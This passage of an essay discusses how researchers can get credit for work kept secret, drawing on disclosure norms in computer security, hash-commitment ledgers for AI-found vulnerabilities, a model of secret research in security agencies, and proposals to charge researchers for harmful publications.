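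Trusted circles also leak. In 1539 Tartaglia told Girolamo Cardano his method after Cardano promised to keep it secret. Cardano later learned that another mathematician had found a solution before Tartaglia, considered himself free of the promise and published in 1545. He credited both men, but people still call the result Cardano's formula. Thane Ruthenis's rule for sharing dangerous ideas makes a similar exception for anything the listener learns independently, so it could lead to a similar dispute.

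An alignment organisation could reduce this risk by recording who contributed an idea when it first shares it. Conjecture's policy already required a list of everyone who knew each secret. Adding contributors and dates to that list would give departing employees some evidence of their work, if the organisation agreed to confirm it to future employers. But praise from such a small group would be weaker evidence than a result that strangers have tested.

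### Credit for finding security flaws

Computer security has the most developed system for crediting work that is temporarily secret. Experts disagreed for years about whether to keep flaws private or publish them immediately, but most now accept coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. The public notice usually names the finder, who can use the credit to get work, and some companies also pay a reward.

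Babbush and colleagues note that the delay for ordinary software is usually a few months. It can be much longer for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in hardware. Trail of Bits recommends waiting another 30 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install it.

AI has made the system for disclosing software flaws much busier, and Anthropic has added hash commitments to it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on April 7 that the company's model had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them still unrepaired. They published hashes of some of the findings so that readers could check their claims later. They promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

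The public ledger on Anthropic's (2026) vulnerability disclosure dashboard had 7,349 entries by November 2. Each entry shows only a hash and a date until the company reports the flaw, then adds its severity, and names the software once the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger with a label. This makes mistakes harder to hide among thousands of claims than if people could reveal only their successful commitments.

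The dates are less reliable than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or posted the hash. In a dispute over who was first, a rival could reasonably accept only the date the hash appeared in public. The published entries also include Anthropic's identifiers but not the finder's name, so they would do little to help an employee get another job.

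Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of repairs to 629, about one in eight. A finder whose credit depended on a repair would often wait a long time, which is one reason a fixed deadline helps.

Alignment researchers would find it difficult to copy the disclosure deadline used in software security. That deadline gives a maintainer time to fix a flaw, after which publishing the details does much less harm. No similar fix would make it safer to publish a discovery about why models lose track of long tasks. Such a discovery stops being dangerous to reveal mainly when other people already know it, and by then one of them will probably have published it and received most of the credit.

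### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A current case shows how little credit researchers can get for a serious finding that is kept secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them.

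The companies did not say who made the discoveries or mention future credit. They also said they would not publish their methods or exact timelines, so outsiders cannot tell which company or researcher was first. The statement contains no hash that could settle this later. The secrecy may be justified, because a date could help an adversary work out which model made the discovery and how hard it was.

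At least one outsider has vouched for the work. After a briefing from the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His judgement gives the public some reason to believe the companies, but it doesn't give individual researchers a public record of their contributions.

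In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described its attacks on HAWK and the weakened AES, neither of which affected any system in use. Because the December findings do affect such systems, both companies plan to move their own to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they have not promised to publish afterwards. If an academic finds the same weaknesses and publishes them before then, that person will get the credit under the priority rule, much as the Americans did over GCHQ's cryptographers.

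The companies could preserve their employees' claims by depositing dated hashes with a government agency, which would keep even the dates private until release. The companies may already have done something similar. Managers presumably know what the finders did, so the finders may have received promotions or bonuses, but those would be hard to show to a university.

### When researchers choose a secret track

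Researchers sometimes prefer secrecy for reasons unrelated to harm or credit. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) modelled a researcher in a national security agency with a risky idea. She can ask her manager for permission to run a pilot study, or run it in secret and show him the results only if they are good. Secrecy here means hiding the study from the manager as well as the public.

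A pilot study causes political damage, such as blame for wasting money or endangering people, and using the finished invention causes more. Whoever authorises a step suffers all of its damage, and the other person suffers only a fraction of it, x. λ is the chance that the study persuades the manager to go ahead, and V is the expected benefit if it does. The damage is k for the study and c for using the invention, which can differ between the two people.

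The manager refuses an open study when λ(V − c) < k, calculated with his own costs. The researcher is willing to run a secret study when λ(V − xc) > k, calculated with hers. She multiplies c by x because the manager, rather than she, will authorise the invention's use.

Suppose both face the same costs, with k = 3, c = 6 and x = ¼. The study has a 30% chance of success, and a success is worth 14 to each.

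- The manager expects to gain 0.3 × (14 − 6) = 2.4 from the study. Authorising it would cost him 3, so he refuses.
- The researcher expects to gain 0.3 × (14 − 1.5) = 3.75. Running it in secret costs her 3, so she goes ahead.

The researcher and her manager want exactly the same thing, but she still hides the study from him. He is also better off not knowing, because he bears only a quarter of the study's cost and expects a net gain of 2.4 − 0.75 = 1.65. Joseph and Poznansky show that a manager in this position will not monitor the researcher even if monitoring is free.

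The model predicts secret research in two situations. In one, nobody knows whether the idea will be very useful or very harmful, and a cheap study could settle it. In the other, the idea looks promising but the study itself would be controversial. It also predicts that secret studies will fail more often than open ones, but that their rare successes will be more radical. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two CIA projects: the first reconnaissance satellite and MKULTRA, an attempt at mind control. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't show how often it operates.

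The model leaves out recognition, but it can be added. If the researcher also loses one point of recognition by working in secret, she gives up 4 points in total for an expected gain of 3.75, so she drops the idea. A credible promise of later credit worth more than a quarter of a point would change her mind. This would be good if she had a promising way to detect deception that her managers were too cautious to test, but it would also encourage her to run a dangerous experiment that they were right to forbid. An organisation that credits secret work therefore needs someone who knows about the work while it is going on, as Conjecture's coordinator did.

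### Counting harm against a researcher

One reader responded to Kulveit's complaint by suggesting negative credit for harmful work, and compared the idea to a pollution tax. The reader also wanted someone to quantify how much particular actions had added to the risk from AI by speeding up the race to build it.

Quantum computing shows why a field might need such a penalty. Babbush and colleagues observe that researchers in that field gain prestige by improving attacks on cryptography, while many consider it taboo to discuss the consequences. A researcher who is credited for a better attack but not blamed for its consequences has little personal reason to withhold it.

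The harm from publishing is hard to measure, partly because several people often contribute to it. Suppose two papers together save capabilities researchers a year, but neither saves any time alone. Blaming each author for the full year would count the harm twice. Splitting the blame equally seems fair if the papers came out at the same time, but less so if the second author knew what the first paper made possible.

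A charge for harm could also suppress useful work. Suppose a paper has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. On average it does 9 units of good and 5 of harm, so it is worth publishing. If its author would receive only 3 units of credit but be charged for all the harm, she would expect to lose 2 and would not publish it. Papers that warn of a danger would be especially likely to be withheld, because their benefits are often hard to trace to one author. To prevent this, the community would have to credit those benefits as carefully as it charged for the harm.

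The size of the harm also depends on when someone else would have published the same thing. This is usually impossible to observe, but occasionally becomes visible when a result is withheld. Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits about two months after the team announced them and about a year after Gidney found the improvement. Open publication in March would therefore have given attackers the circuits about two months sooner, or somewhat more if the announcement sped up Schrottenloher's work.

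Hash commitments could provide more evidence of this kind. If many alignment researchers made them for ideas they were withholding, the time between each commitment and someone else's publication of the idea would show how long such ideas usually stay undiscovered. A typical gap of six weeks would suggest that most people who publish similar papers deserve little blame, while a gap of five years would make the charge much more serious. The figures would omit ideas that nobody else ever published, which may include the ones most worth withholding.
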